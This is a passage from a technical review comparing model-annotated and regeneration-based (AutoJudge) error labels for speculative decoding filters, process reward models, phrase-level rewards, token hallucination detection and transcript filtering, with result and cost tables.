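Regenerated labels don't fully fit the theory either. With sampling, a harmless swap is more likely to be followed by a different answer, and so be falsely labeled "harmful", on a problem that the target model solves 60% of the time than on one it solves 95% of the time. A filter trained on these labels might become too cautious on hard problems, which would mainly reduce speed. The mistakes also aren't independent, because one wrong label in the AutoJudge search changes the text that all later tests start from.

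The theory also assumes a classifier flexible enough to represent the true scores, and a linear filter may not be. Menon and colleagues cite a result by Long and Servedio that linear classifiers trained with common loss functions can perform little better than guessing, even when labels flip uniformly at random. That is a worst case, but it means the ranking isn't guaranteed to be preserved in practice.

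A badly placed threshold is an unlikely cause of the gap. Sun and colleagues compared the two filters over a range of thresholds, so if both ranked the tokens equally well, they would have matched at some setting. The training data is a more plausible alternative explanation. Qwen3-Max labeled only 2,000 solutions, all of them wrong, while the AutoJudge labels came from the whole GSM8K training set. The draft model also wrote those 2,000 solutions alone, but in use the filter reads text that the two models wrote together. These differences could produce a weaker filter even if every label were correct.

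One could tell these explanations apart by labelling the same few hundred mismatches with both methods and then regenerating the answer many times for each mismatch. This would show how often each method is wrong, and on which tokens.

### Labels that cover too much text

Marking a whole clause also produces false labels, one for every harmless word in it. How much damage a false label does depends on whether the word comes before or after the real error, because a hidden state encodes only the text up to its own token.

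In the problem about James's letters, Qwen3-Max marked "2 * 3 = 6 pages per week" and the full stop after it. If the false part is "per week", six of the nine marked items come before the error. At the "2", the model's hidden state resembles the start of many correct calculations, so labelling that token as an error trains the filter to flag ordinary arithmetic. To accept as many tokens as before, the filter then needs a looser threshold, which lets more real errors through.

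False labels on tokens after the error probably matter less. The hidden states there may contain signs of the mistake, and a filter that catches the error is never applied to the text that follows it.

Coarse decisions do damage too. When Sun and colleagues had their label-free filter judge whole lines instead of single tokens, it lost 2 to 5 percentage points of accuracy at the same number of accepted tokens. That filter measures how far the two models' predictions differ by the KL divergence,

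D = Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

where *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the target and draft models give to token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the models agree completely and grows as they diverge.

The average over a line can depend heavily on the line's length. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, one bad token has a divergence of 6, and every other token in the line has 0.1. In a line of 30 tokens the average is just under 0.3, so the filter accepts the bad token along with the rest. In a line of 10 the average is 0.69, so the filter rejects the whole line, including nine good tokens. Sun and colleagues give variation in length as one reason a single threshold works badly for whole steps.

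Sun and colleagues ran this test only on their label-free filter. They also argue that this filter uses the same information as a trained linear filter. For any two candidate tokens, the target and draft models can differ in how much more probable they make one than the other. The KL divergence is approximately a weighted sum of the squares of these differences, and they show that a linear filter can be written as a weighted sum of the differences themselves. On GSM8K, the average divergence also rose steadily with the AutoJudge filter's score.

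The mathematical link is weaker than it sounds. By the same argument, nearly any linear filter on the two models' hidden states, even one trained on bad labels, can be written this way. The proof also uses the hidden states that predict the mismatched token, whereas the AutoJudge filter uses the states that encode it, one position later. The correlation on GSM8K is better evidence that the two methods pick out similar tokens, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a trained filter would lose if its labels covered whole lines.

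## What happened when filters were trained on each kind of label

Only one published experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of label directly. Sun and colleagues trained one filter on Qwen3-Max's labels and another on labels from the AutoJudge search. They tested both on GSM8K, with Llama 3.2 1B drafting for Llama 3.1 8B, and plotted accuracy against the number of draft tokens accepted per pass of the target model. The filter trained on Qwen3-Max's labels was consistently worse where accuracy stayed close to the target model's.

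In other results for the same two models, ordinary speculative decoding accepted 10.6 draft tokens per pass and solved 87.75% of the problems. The AutoJudge filter raised the number of accepted tokens to 14.1 while lowering accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points, but raising it to 17.3 lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. A user willing to accept a one-point loss therefore gains only about four tokens per pass with AutoJudge, the better of the two filters, and fewer with the other.

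Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to marks on tokens that look suspicious but don't decide the answer, and say that a little of this noise is enough to do harm in a strict setting. They don't report precision or recall for Qwen3-Max's labels against the AutoJudge ones. Calculating either would have required a new run, because the two sets of labels are for different texts.

### How far the comparison reaches

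The experiment used one annotator, one prompt, one pair of models and one set of problems. Sun and colleagues show the result only as a curve, and report neither the size of the gap nor any repeat runs. They tested on 400 problems, so an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between the filters is more certain than that because both were tested on the same problems, but a gap of one point is only four problems. The gap appeared at several thresholds, which makes it somewhat more credible, but all of those results come from the same two filters and the same 400 problems.

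The two training sets also differed in size and in the kind of text, but size is probably not the main problem. Qwen3-Max's 2,000 solutions would contain 200,000 tokens even if each were only 100 tokens long, and Bachmann and colleagues trained a successful filter on 30,000 tokens. The AutoJudge filters for programming also worked well, though they were trained on only about 27,000 mismatches.

The kind of text labelled seems to matter more. Qwen3-Max labelled solutions that the draft model wrote alone. Both models would have chosen many of the tokens in them, so a filter never has to judge those tokens. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they trained on all the tokens or only on the mismatches.

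A fairer test would run the AutoJudge search on the same 2,000 problems, which should give about 34,000 mismatches, and have the annotator label those same mismatches. The two filters would then differ only in their labels.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a newer annotator. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* retested AutoJudge in July 2026, but only with regenerated labels. Qwen3-Max dates from 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since identified the exact wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions. A repeat might well show a smaller gap, but a more accurate annotator is unlikely to close it completely, since it still has no access to what the target model would write next.

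### What filters trained on regenerated labels achieve

The AutoJudge filter is a strong baseline. Garipov and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with Llama 8B drafting for Llama 70B. The target model accepted over 40 tokens per pass, about twice as many as in ordinary speculative decoding, and accuracy fell by at most one point. On programming tasks, it accepted over 22 tokens per pass, and accuracy fell by about two points. The filter clearly beat the top-K rule, which keeps a draft token if it is among the target model's K most likely tokens.

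The gains in speed were smaller. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent, with speed relative to ordinary speculative decoding in brackets. Results run from the strictest threshold to the loosest. In the last row, the target model's weights didn't fit on the graphics card, so the computer had to fetch them from main memory on every pass.

| Draft and target | Strictest | | | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
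| 1B and 8B | 83.1 (1.01×) | 80.2 (1.14×) | 79.8 (1.15×) | 77.4 (1.17×) |
| 8B and 70B | 92.0 (1.00×) | 91.9 (1.11×) | 89.9 (1.49×) | 88.0 (1.52×) |
| 8B and 405B | 96.1 (1.01×) | 93.4 (1.16×) | 92.5 (1.17×) | 91.5 (1.20×) |
| 8B and 70B, weights in main memory | 95.4 (1.20×) | 94.8 (1.31×) | 93.4 (1.59×) | 90.4 (1.98×) |

These figures depend heavily on how many tokens the draft model writes at a time. At the second threshold for the 8B and 70B pair, the system wrote 80.6 tokens per second. That is 1.98 times the speed of ordinary speculative decoding if both methods draft 32 tokens at a time, but only 1.11 times if the ordinary method drafts 8, its best setting. The second comparison is the relevant one for choosing between the methods.

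### Filters trained on human labels

Human annotators also label tokens by reading, so their labels help show whether reading is the problem, but the evidence conflicts. Bachmann and colleagues trained a filter on human labels and preserved the target model's accuracy almost exactly. When Garipov and colleagues tried to recreate the procedure, their filter accepted fewer tokens and lost more accuracy than the top-K rule.

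| | Bachmann and colleagues | Garipov and colleagues' re-creation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 167 |
| Answers | One correct and one wrong for each question | One from each of three Llama models, 501 in all |
| What the annotators marked | Where the mistake is | Whether accepting the token would lead to a wrong final answer |
| Draft and target models | 8B and 70B, 8B and 405B | 1B and 8B |
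| Draft tokens accepted per pass | 18.8 and 19.7 | Fewer than with the top-K rule |

In Bachmann and colleagues' data, correct tokens outnumbered wrong ones by about 20 to 1, so the training set included only about 1,400 errors. In an optimised program for running the models, their filter sped up the 8B and 405B pair from 59 to 129 tokens per second and the 8B and 70B pair from 77 to 142.

Garipov and colleagues blame the annotation for their poor result. People may label borderline cases inconsistently, make mistakes over hundreds of answers, and overlook how later tokens interact, whereas the automated search tests combinations of tokens directly. The re-creation also required annotators to predict whether each token would make the final answer wrong, which is harder than marking where a mistake is, as Bachmann and colleagues did. Annotators spent about a minute per answer, or 8 to 10 hours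 in total, which is very little time for such predictions.

The choice of questions may have contributed too. Only 71 of the 167 were mathematical, while the test, GSM8K, is all math. When Bachmann and colleagues removed all programming examples from their training data, accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, fell from 86.6% to 80.4%, though it stayed above the draft model's 71.3%. Some of the re-creation's 501 answers must also have been correct, so there were probably far fewer errors to learn from than that total might suggest.

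The difference in test models may matter most. Sun and colleagues tested AutoJudge on two pairs of draft and target models. At a speed-up of about 1.27 times, it lost 4.1 points with a 1B draft and an 8B target, but only 0.9 with an 8B draft and a 70B target. An 8B draft model makes fewer serious mistakes than a 1B one, and a 70B target model can presumably recover from more of the mistakes that are accepted. Bachmann and colleagues tested only the larger pairs, so some of their success may have come from the models rather than the labels.

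Qwen3-Max's labels and the re-created human labels, both made by reading, failed with the 1B and 8B models on GSM8K. Bachmann and colleagues' success shows that such labels can be good enough with larger models. Nobody seems to have tested a larger pair with a filter trained on an annotator model's labels, so those labels might still work well there.

### A rule that needs no labels

Sun and colleagues' main proposal does without labels altogether. It uses the KL divergence, the measure of how far the two models' predictions differ, and treats each draft token as follows:

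1. If the token is the target model's own top choice, keep it.
2. If it isn't, and the target model gives its top choice a probability above 0.9, reject the draft token.
3. In all other cases, keep the token if the KL divergence is below a chosen threshold, and reject it otherwise.

An earlier paper, *Fuzzy Speculative Decoding for a Tunable Accuracy-Runtime Tradeoff* (2025), also uses the divergence between the models to decide which tokens to accept.

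The table applies the rule to three invented positions in the shirt problem, with a threshold of 0.3. For simplicity, only two tokens are possible at each position.

| Target's choice and draft's choice | Target's probabilities | Draft's probabilities | KL divergence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "falls", "drops" | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.08 | Keep "drops" |
| "2", "3" in "10% of 20 is" | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.43 | Reject "3" |
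| "18", "20" in "10% of" | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.02 | Keep "20" |

The last decision is a mistake, because taking 10% of 20 instead of 18 leads to the wrong price. The rule can't detect this because it measures only how much the models disagree, not what depends on the choice. However, a mismatch can have a low divergence only if both models are fairly undecided between the two tokens. Sun and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit on the divergence that rises as the models prefer their own choices more strongly. Conversely, *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) calculates how small the divergence must be to guarantee that a draft token passes. The rule should therefore make most of its mistakes where the target model was close to choosing the draft token.

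Neither this rule nor a trained filter catches an error that both models make, because the algorithm accepts any token they agree on. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because speculative decoding is meant to reproduce the target model's behaviour, not improve on it.

### The KL rule against the trained filter

Sun and colleagues measured both methods on GSM8K in vLLM. Each row pairs settings with similar speeds. Speeds are relative to ordinary speculative decoding, which scored 82.5% with the smaller models and 93.0% with the larger ones.

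| Draft and target | AutoJudge accuracy (%) | AutoJudge speed | KL rule accuracy (%) | KL rule speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B and 8B | 82.5 | 1.02× | 82.8 | 1.03× |
| 1B and 8B | 80.3 | 1.17× | 81.0 | 1.18× |
| 1B and 8B | 79.4 | 1.23× | 81.1 | 1.26× |
| 1B and 8B | 78.4 | 1.27× | 79.5 | 1.33× |
| 1B and 8B | 75.6 | 1.40× | 77.1 | 1.60× |
| 8B and 70B | 92.8 | 1.13× | 92.7 | 1.12× |
| 8B and 70B | 92.5 | 1.22× | 91.9 | 1.24× |
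| 8B and 70B | 92.1 | 1.28× | 91.9 | 1.30× |
| 8B and 70B | 91.1 | 1.35× | 91.3 | 1.37× |
| 8B and 70B | 90.0 | 1.45× | 90.3 | 1.45× |

The KL rule is more accurate than the trained filter with the smaller models and about as accurate with the larger ones. At two of the stricter settings for the larger pair, the trained filter is slightly more accurate, by 0.6 and 0.2 points. Good labels should help most at these settings, but the advantage is too small to mean much.

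Differences of about a point may well be chance in these experiments. Sun and colleagues also tested the KL rule without its second step, the 0.9 limit. That step can only make the rule stricter, so it should protect accuracy if it has any effect. But at the three looser thresholds, the rule scored 1.1 to 1.4 points higher without it.

The KL rule's lead with the smaller models may also be partly due to a weak reimplementation of AutoJudge. At a threshold of 0.09, Sun and colleagues' AutoJudge filter scored 79.4% at 1.23 times the ordinary speed. With the same two models and threshold, Garipov and colleagues reported 82.0% at 1.26 times when both methods drafted 32 tokens at a time, which is about as good as the KL rule. But the two teams' set-ups differ, and the ordinary method ran more than twice as fast in Garipov and colleagues' test, so we can't tell from these figures which method is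 better.

Speed measurements of this kind don't transfer easily to other systems. Xia, Ribar and Balanca (2026), in *A Practical Investigation of Training-free Relaxed Speculative Decoding*, estimate the speed-up over the target model alone as

(accepted tokens + 1) / (1 + drafted tokens × *c*)

where *c* is the time the draft model takes for one token, divided by the time the target model takes. For a pair of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, they measured *c* at 0.27 when each model ran separately, but 0.85 in vLLM's standard speculative decoding. If the draft model writes five tokens and the target model accepts three, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.7 times in the first case and a slowdown of about a quarter in the second. Looser rules may also change the length of the answers, which affects the total time.

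### Harder mathematics and other tasks

The KL rule did better than the trained filter on harder mathematics. Sun and colleagues tested both on the most difficult problems in MATH-500, using an AutoJudge filter trained only on GSM8K. With the smaller models, the KL rule raised the number of accepted tokens from 13.9 to 32.0 and lost less than one point of accuracy. With the larger models, it raised the number from 13.2 to 26.7 and lost about 1.5 points. The AutoJudge filter lost clearly more accuracy, about as much as the top-K rule. Garipov and colleagues had found the same weakness on another set of hard MATH problems, where their GSM8K-trained filter did worse than the top-K rule at most settings.

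This is an argument only against using labels from the wrong kind of problem, since none of these tests trained the filter on hard mathematics. But regenerating answers for every new subject takes a lot of compute, and the KL rule doesn't require it.

The filter sometimes transfers well to other tasks. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* trained an AutoJudge filter on GSM8K and LiveCodeBench for two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. On MATH, it was more accurate than ordinary speculative decoding over a wide range of settings. On some other tasks its results were unstable, and a looser setting sometimes gave higher accuracy than a stricter one. The study didn't test Sun and colleagues' rule, so there is still no independent comparison of that rule with AutoJudge.

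In the same study, a filter trained mostly on programming labels solved 57.9% of programming tasks, while one trained mostly on mathematics labels solved 76.7%. One possible reason is that few programming mismatches change the outcome, so a filter trained on them gives lower risk scores and accepts more tokens at any fixed threshold. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a looser effective setting rather than a worse ranking of the tokens.

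A filter used outside the subject it was trained on can also fail without any drop in speed, so monitoring speed alone would miss the problem. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding*, applied an AutoJudge filter trained on mathematics to IFEval, a test of following instructions. The filter accepted about as many tokens as before, but the answers got worse.

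Their own method needs no labels either. It runs the target model's last layer several times, each time with a random part of its input switched off, which gives a range of slightly different predictions. It accepts a draft token if the draft model's prediction falls within that range, or if the token is the top prediction in most of the runs. This made decoding 1.09 to 1.33 times as fast as their baseline.

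### Where labels might still help

For a capable draft model working on mathematics or code, the evidence so far gives little reason to collect either kind of label. On LiveCodeBench, the KL rule, which uses no labels, raised the number of accepted tokens from 8.8 to 18.0 for the smaller models with little loss, and was about as good as AutoJudge. For a pair of Qwen3 reasoning models on GSM8K, it raised accepted tokens from 6.9 to 19.2, though the score fell by about two points. Qwen3-Max's labels did worse than regenerated labels on a task where the regenerated labels had no clear advantage over using none.

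Choosing a threshold for the KL rule still requires some problems with known answers. The larger Llama models lost about one point at a threshold of roughly 0.5, while the smaller ones had already lost 1.5 points at 0.3. Xia and colleagues point out that any method that changes the target model's output requires fresh tests of its abilities, which can take a lot of work for a model with many uses. Ordinary speculative decoding avoids the need for these tests, at least in theory.

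Labels may be more useful when the draft model is a small module that predicts the next few tokens from the target model's hidden states, rather than a full language model. Xia and colleagues warn that many label-free rules rely on a draft model that is good at modelling language, so they don't suit these modules. The KL rule probably has this weakness because it compares the two models' complete predictions, but Sun and colleagues tested it only with separate draft models. A trained filter can work from the target model's hidden states alone. Garipov and colleagues combined theirs with EAGLE-2, which uses such a module, and made it 1.14 times as fast on GSM8K. Accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 81.4% at their strictest setting.

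## Tasks where a model's labels are good enough or better

In the one direct comparison of token filters, labels from regenerated answers worked better than labels from an annotator model. The ranking is different for process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only its final answer. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as a reward when training a model to reason.

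### Scoring the steps of a solution

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from three sources:

- From each step of 860,000 solutions, a Qwen mathematics model finished the solution eight times. The step counted as correct if at least one of the eight attempts reached the right answer.
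- Qwen2.5-72B read the same 860,000 solutions and checked each one step by step until it found an error. Its prompt included no reference solution, but it had to write out its analysis before giving a verdict.
- People had labelled about 264,000 examples, all from MATH problems, for an earlier dataset called PRM800K.

The table gives results in percent. The first five columns are ProcessBench scores, which combine the share of flawed solutions where the model finds the first wrong step with the share of correct solutions it accepts as correct. For the best-of-8 column, the model picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

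| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

On average, the annotator model's labels were better than the rollout labels for finding errors, and human labels were better than both with less than a third of the data. But on GSM8K, where Sun and colleagues compared their two filters, the rollout labels did best. The two experiments' results may therefore differ partly because the problems differed in difficulty, and not only because the labels were used differently.

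On OlympiadBench, which has harder problems, the model trained on rollout labels accepted only 41% of the correct solutions, compared with 97% for the model trained on Qwen2.5-72B's labels. It also found the first error in only 13% of the flawed solutions, compared with 25%.

A rollout label records whether the completing model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. *SCAN* (2025) makes this point about the whole method, since a model trained on such labels learns to estimate the completing model's chance of success. If that chance is one in ten, the step is labeled wrong 43% of the time, when all eight attempts fail, and correct the other 57%, when at least one succeeds. This holds for both a sound step in a hard problem and a false step that the model occasionally corrects, so the labels don't distinguish the two. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward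 Models* (2026) reaches a matching theoretical result, that a "correct" label is least reliable when only a few attempts succeeded.

A better completing model doesn't solve this, because it would fail less often after sound steps but also recover more often from false ones.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats a step's correctness as independent of what comes after it. So a process reward model should give the first sentence of "10% of 20 is 3. No, it is 2" a low score, even though AutoJudge's "unimportant" label for the "3" is right for decoding.

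The order reverses in the best-of-8 column, with rollout labels first and human labels last. The gaps are at most one point, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than all three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test checking only final answers. The model writing the solutions often reached a right answer through a wrong step, and a scorer that gives such solutions low scores loses points. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. On average over its four sets, a model trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2% of them, and one trained on an open collection of rollout labels found it in 3.8%.

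The best scoring rule also differed between the two kinds of model. With rollout labels, best-of-8 worked best when the researchers ranked solutions by the last step's score alone, as one would expect if every score is a forecast of the final answer. With labels from people or from Qwen2.5-72B, it worked better to multiply the step scores or take the lowest.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and Qwen2.5-72B agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. A model trained on that subset found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all of Qwen2.5-72B's labels. Requiring agreement therefore reduced the training data needed but didn't clearly raise accuracy compared with using Qwen2.5-72B's labels alone.

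Their final 7-billion-parameter model, which used the same filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B, the annotator that had helped to label its data. It's hard to say how much the filter contributed, because the final model was also trained on a larger collection, with six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems. The researchers report no model trained at that scale on the annotator's labels alone.

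Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024. Current models locate wrong steps far more accurately, so repeating the experiment with one of them would probably show a larger advantage for the annotator on hard problems.

### Marked phrases as a reward

A process reward model needs labels on the right step, but other kinds of training can work with labels that are only roughly in the right place. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses and learns from rewards. The usual method, PPO, gives one reward to the whole response. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives rewards to particular phrases instead.

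GPT-4o first reasoned about a response, then wrote a short critique and quoted the phrases it praised or faulted. For programs, it also received the test results. Tokens in praised phrases got a reward of +1, tokens in faulted phrases got −1, and all other tokens got 0. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to write critiques and quote phrases in the same way, and it supplied the rewards for training another Llama model.

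The table compares this with PPO. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the response to a reference response.

| Reward | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Programs that passed their tests (%) | Question answering (AlpacaEval, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per response (PPO) | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Marked phrases | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |
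| Marked phrases, without reasoning first | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |

Wang and colleagues report that under 3% of GPT-4o's annotations were incorrect, and that most of these were phrases too broad or only loosely tied to the critique. They don't say how many annotations they checked. Elsewhere they report about 95% accuracy for marks on summaries, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher.

The marks used in training were much rougher, because they came from the Llama model imitating GPT-4o. In question answering, GPT-4o had penalised only 46% of the tokens that Llama penalised, and Llama missed 78% of the tokens that GPT-4o penalised. Some of these mismatches must have been reasonable alternatives, since GPT-4o was instructed to mark only the most important phrases. Agreement was still poor, but training with Llama's marks beat PPO.

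Averaging probably explains much of this. A harmless word may fall inside a faulted clause in one response and a praised clause in another. Over thousands of responses, many of its undeserved penalties cancel out, while real faults are penalised repeatedly.

Wang and colleagues also argue that false marks do more harm here than missed ones. An unmarked phrase leaves the model with a little less to learn from, but a false mark gives it a reward with the wrong sign, which trains it in the wrong direction. In speculative decoding, missed errors do more harm.

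Training tolerates imprecise labels only up to a point. When GPT-4o marked phrases without reasoning first, the trained model solved fewer programming tasks than the PPO model and even the original Llama model, which solved 61.1%. Labelling individual tokens throughout the text also did badly. Those labels covered about 70% of the tokens, including many verbs and function words, whereas the phrase marks covered about 30%. The resulting model scored 0.196 on ROUGE-L, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. Marking a clause when one word is at fault therefore seems to do little damage, but marking most of the text removes the benefit.

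The same training with human feedback gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, slightly below the 0.291 with GPT-4o's marks. GPT-4o's marks were therefore good enough to train on, and about as good as people's. The experiment didn't include regenerated labels, so the two kinds of model label can't be compared here.

### Finding errors and giving hints

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained small models to find the wrong tokens in mathematical solutions. Their system, TokenHD, gets its training labels from several annotators:

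1. GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each problem.
2. Four models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model) each read a solution several times and quote every fragment that they consider wrong.
3. When a quotation doesn't match the solution exactly, o4-mini looks for the original wording. This raised the share of usable quotations from 64% to 98%.
4. A script converts the fragments into token labels and averages them. Annotators count for more if they agreed better with the two strongest models, GPT-5 and o3, on a small sample.
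5. The script drops any solution with a wrong answer in which the annotators found no error. It also drops solutions where no token reached an average of 0.5, which means that the annotators didn't agree on a place.

Judged against the labels from GPT-5 and o3, a weighted average of the four annotators had an F1 score of 78, compared with 60 for a plain average. The weak annotators evidently added a lot of noise when all four counted equally.

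About 49,000 solutions remained for training. The 8-billion-parameter detector reached an F1 of 64.6 on wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems. This was higher than the scores of three of the models that labelled its data, including GPT-4.1 at 46.6, but lower than o4-mini's 71.4. A 0.6-billion-parameter detector scored 63.6. The larger detector left 98.7% of the tokens in correct solutions unmarked.

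These scores measure agreement with GPT-5 and o3. People rated a sample of the reference marks 4.6 out of 5 for mathematics and science, though they had help from another language model. The detectors' scores also depend on the kind of text they were trained on. On two sets of programming tasks, the detector trained only on mathematics scored 49 and 41. Adding programs to its training data raised these scores to 74 and 70.

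If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 65 means the detector misses about a third of the wrong tokens, which would be far too many for a token filter in a strict setting. Min and colleagues tried the marks as hints instead. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to three attempts to correct its own wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems, with one of four kinds of hint.

| Hint | Corrected at the first attempt (%) | Corrected within three attempts (%) |
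|---|---|---|
| None, except that the answer is wrong | 8.5 | 16.9 |
| Suspect paragraphs | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Suspect tokens | 11.4 | 19.9 |
| The reference marks | 14.4 | 20.3 |

The percentages fit a test set of about 236 wrong solutions. On that basis, GPT-4o-mini corrected 40 solutions with no hint, 45 with marked paragraphs, 47 with marked tokens and 48 with the reference marks. Token hints therefore led to only two more corrections than paragraph hints, and even the reference marks led to only eight more than no hint. Finer marks led to more corrections at the first attempt, 27 against 21, but that difference is also too small to rely on.

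Precision matters little here, probably because the model has the whole solution in its context and can find an error near the mark or ignore a mark that looks wrong.

Choosing between complete solutions is even less demanding, because it doesn't require locating errors exactly. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten new solutions to each of the same problems, and the researchers picked the one with the lowest average error score. This gave the right answer 31.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for choosing the most common answer (majority voting). The comparison somewhat favors the detector, because GPT-4o-mini had already got all of these problems wrong once, which puts majority voting at a disadvantage.

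### Leaving mistakes out of successful transcripts

A model that learns by imitating successful solutions will also imitate the mistakes in them. *ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this when a developer reuses transcripts saved from earlier reinforcement learning. An automatic check discards every transcript of a failed attempt. An annotator model then reads the rest and marks what isn't worth imitating. The marked text stays in the transcript as context, but the model isn't trained to reproduce it.

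Regeneration is badly suited to this job because every one of these transcripts succeeded despite its mistakes. The team used GLM-5.2 to sort samples of the excluded text by type. The excluded text was mainly a mistake that the model later corrected in about 70% of the sampled mathematics transcripts, and mainly an unnecessary detour in 68–77% of the programming transcripts. Labeling this text by the final result would mark most of it as harmless.

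Transcripts of software agents are long, and they mix the model's own words with commands and their output. *ROSS* splits the annotation of these into two stages:

1. One model reads the transcript and lists the errors in each step. It checks claims separately from commands, and it doesn't count a reasonable test as an error just because the test failed. If the agent left out something necessary, the model notes the omission but marks nothing, since there is no text to mark.
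2. A second model finds the smallest piece of text that contains each whole error. It can also mark correct text beside the error as protected.

If the second model can't place an error without guessing or damaging good text, the transcript stays out of the training data. This directly addresses the most common fault in annotators' marks, which is that they cover too much text.

The team tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real problems in software projects. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters fixed 64.2% of them before training, 65.2% after training on its full successful transcripts, and 68.4% after training on the annotated transcripts. The two training runs used different transcripts and left out different tokens, so the annotations may not account for all of the gain.

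Tests on single answers separate the two effects. GLM-5.2 marked the text to keep, and a second call checked that the selection was correct and complete by itself. With identical examples from a run covering mathematics, programming and instruction following, the model averaged 58.5% over six benchmarks after training on all the text and 62.2% after training only on the selected text. After separate runs on mathematics and programming, the gains from training only on the selected text were smaller, between 0.4 and 1.9 points.

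Training on less text didn't always help. After the mathematics run, the model trained on the full text of all successful solutions scored up to 2.2 points higher on programming and instruction following than the model trained on selected text.

False marks and withheld transcripts did little harm because the team had so much material. In the mathematics run, annotation removed 22% of 35,700 successful solutions, which left nearly 28,000. A developer training a token filter could also leave out doubtful labels, but that might remove the borderline tokens that a strict filter most needs to learn.

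### Choosing between the two kinds of label

Someone choosing how to label errors can first ask whether the task depends on what is wrong in the text or on what would change the result. Scoring steps, writing feedback and cleaning up training data depend on what is wrong, so a strong model that reads the text is the natural annotator. Speculative decoding depends on what would change the result, as does a search program that chooses which of several unfinished solutions to continue. Zhang and colleagues suggest that forecasts of future success suit such a search better than judgements of the current step, which makes rollout labels the better choice there.

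Whether a model's labels are good enough also depends on how much damage a missed error does, and how much a false mark on a harmless word does. A false mark in a hint wastes some of the model's attention. In reinforcement learning it is one bad signal among thousands, and in a large store of transcripts it removes a few words of usable text. Annotator models often mark too much, so they suit uses where false marks do little harm. They are a poor choice if a single missed error can ruin an answer, unless someone has measured how many they miss.

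Testing whether a different reply would have changed the outcome of a long conversation may require a real user to continue from that reply, which can be impossible. For such cases, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) has a model judge the unfinished conversation directly. The paper acknowledges that this makes the labels noisier, and recommends calibrating the judge and combining several annotators where possible.

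## Costs, and procedures that mix the two methods

Having a model mark errors is much cheaper than regenerating answers, though the published figures are in different units. Sun and colleagues paid about $10 for Qwen3-Max to mark 2,000 solutions, which used about 2 million tokens. For the AutoJudge search, Garipov and colleagues report seconds per problem and one bill for running a model on another company's servers, while Sun and colleagues report GPU hours.

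| Source of labels | What the figure covers | Reported cost | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 2,000 wrong GSM8K solutions | $10 | Half a cent |
| AutoJudge, 1B and 8B models | One GSM8K problem | 65.6 seconds | 65.6 seconds |
| AutoJudge, 8B and 70B | One GSM8K problem | 706.4 seconds | 706.4 seconds |
| AutoJudge, 8B and 70B | One LiveCodeBench task | 449 seconds | 449 seconds |
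| AutoJudge with a 70B model, as measured by Sun and colleagues | GSM8K training set | Over 2,700 GPU hours | About 22 GPU minutes |
| AutoJudge, 8B and 405B, through an API | Number of problems not stated | About $800 | 11 cents, if it covered the whole training set |
| People | 501 answers | 8 to 10 hours | About a minute |

Several of these figures aren't directly comparable. Garipov and colleagues don't state how many GPUs each job used, so their seconds aren't GPU seconds. At 706.4 seconds each, about 7,470 training problems take 1,466 hours. Sun and colleagues' figure is 1.8 times that, which would make sense if each job ran on two GPUs, about the minimum for a 70B model. The human figure leaves out wages. The amount of labelling per example also varies, since AutoJudge tests about 17 mismatches in each GSM8K problem while Qwen3-Max marks a few phrases.

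Neither team gives a price for GPU time, but the comparison with the 70B model hardly depends on it. At 0.36 GPU hours per problem, regeneration would match Qwen3-Max's half a cent only if a GPU cost 1.4 cents an hour. At $2 an hour, a round figure assumed here for illustration, the sums are:

- For the 8B and 70B models, 2,700 hours × $2 = $5,400, or 72 cents per problem.
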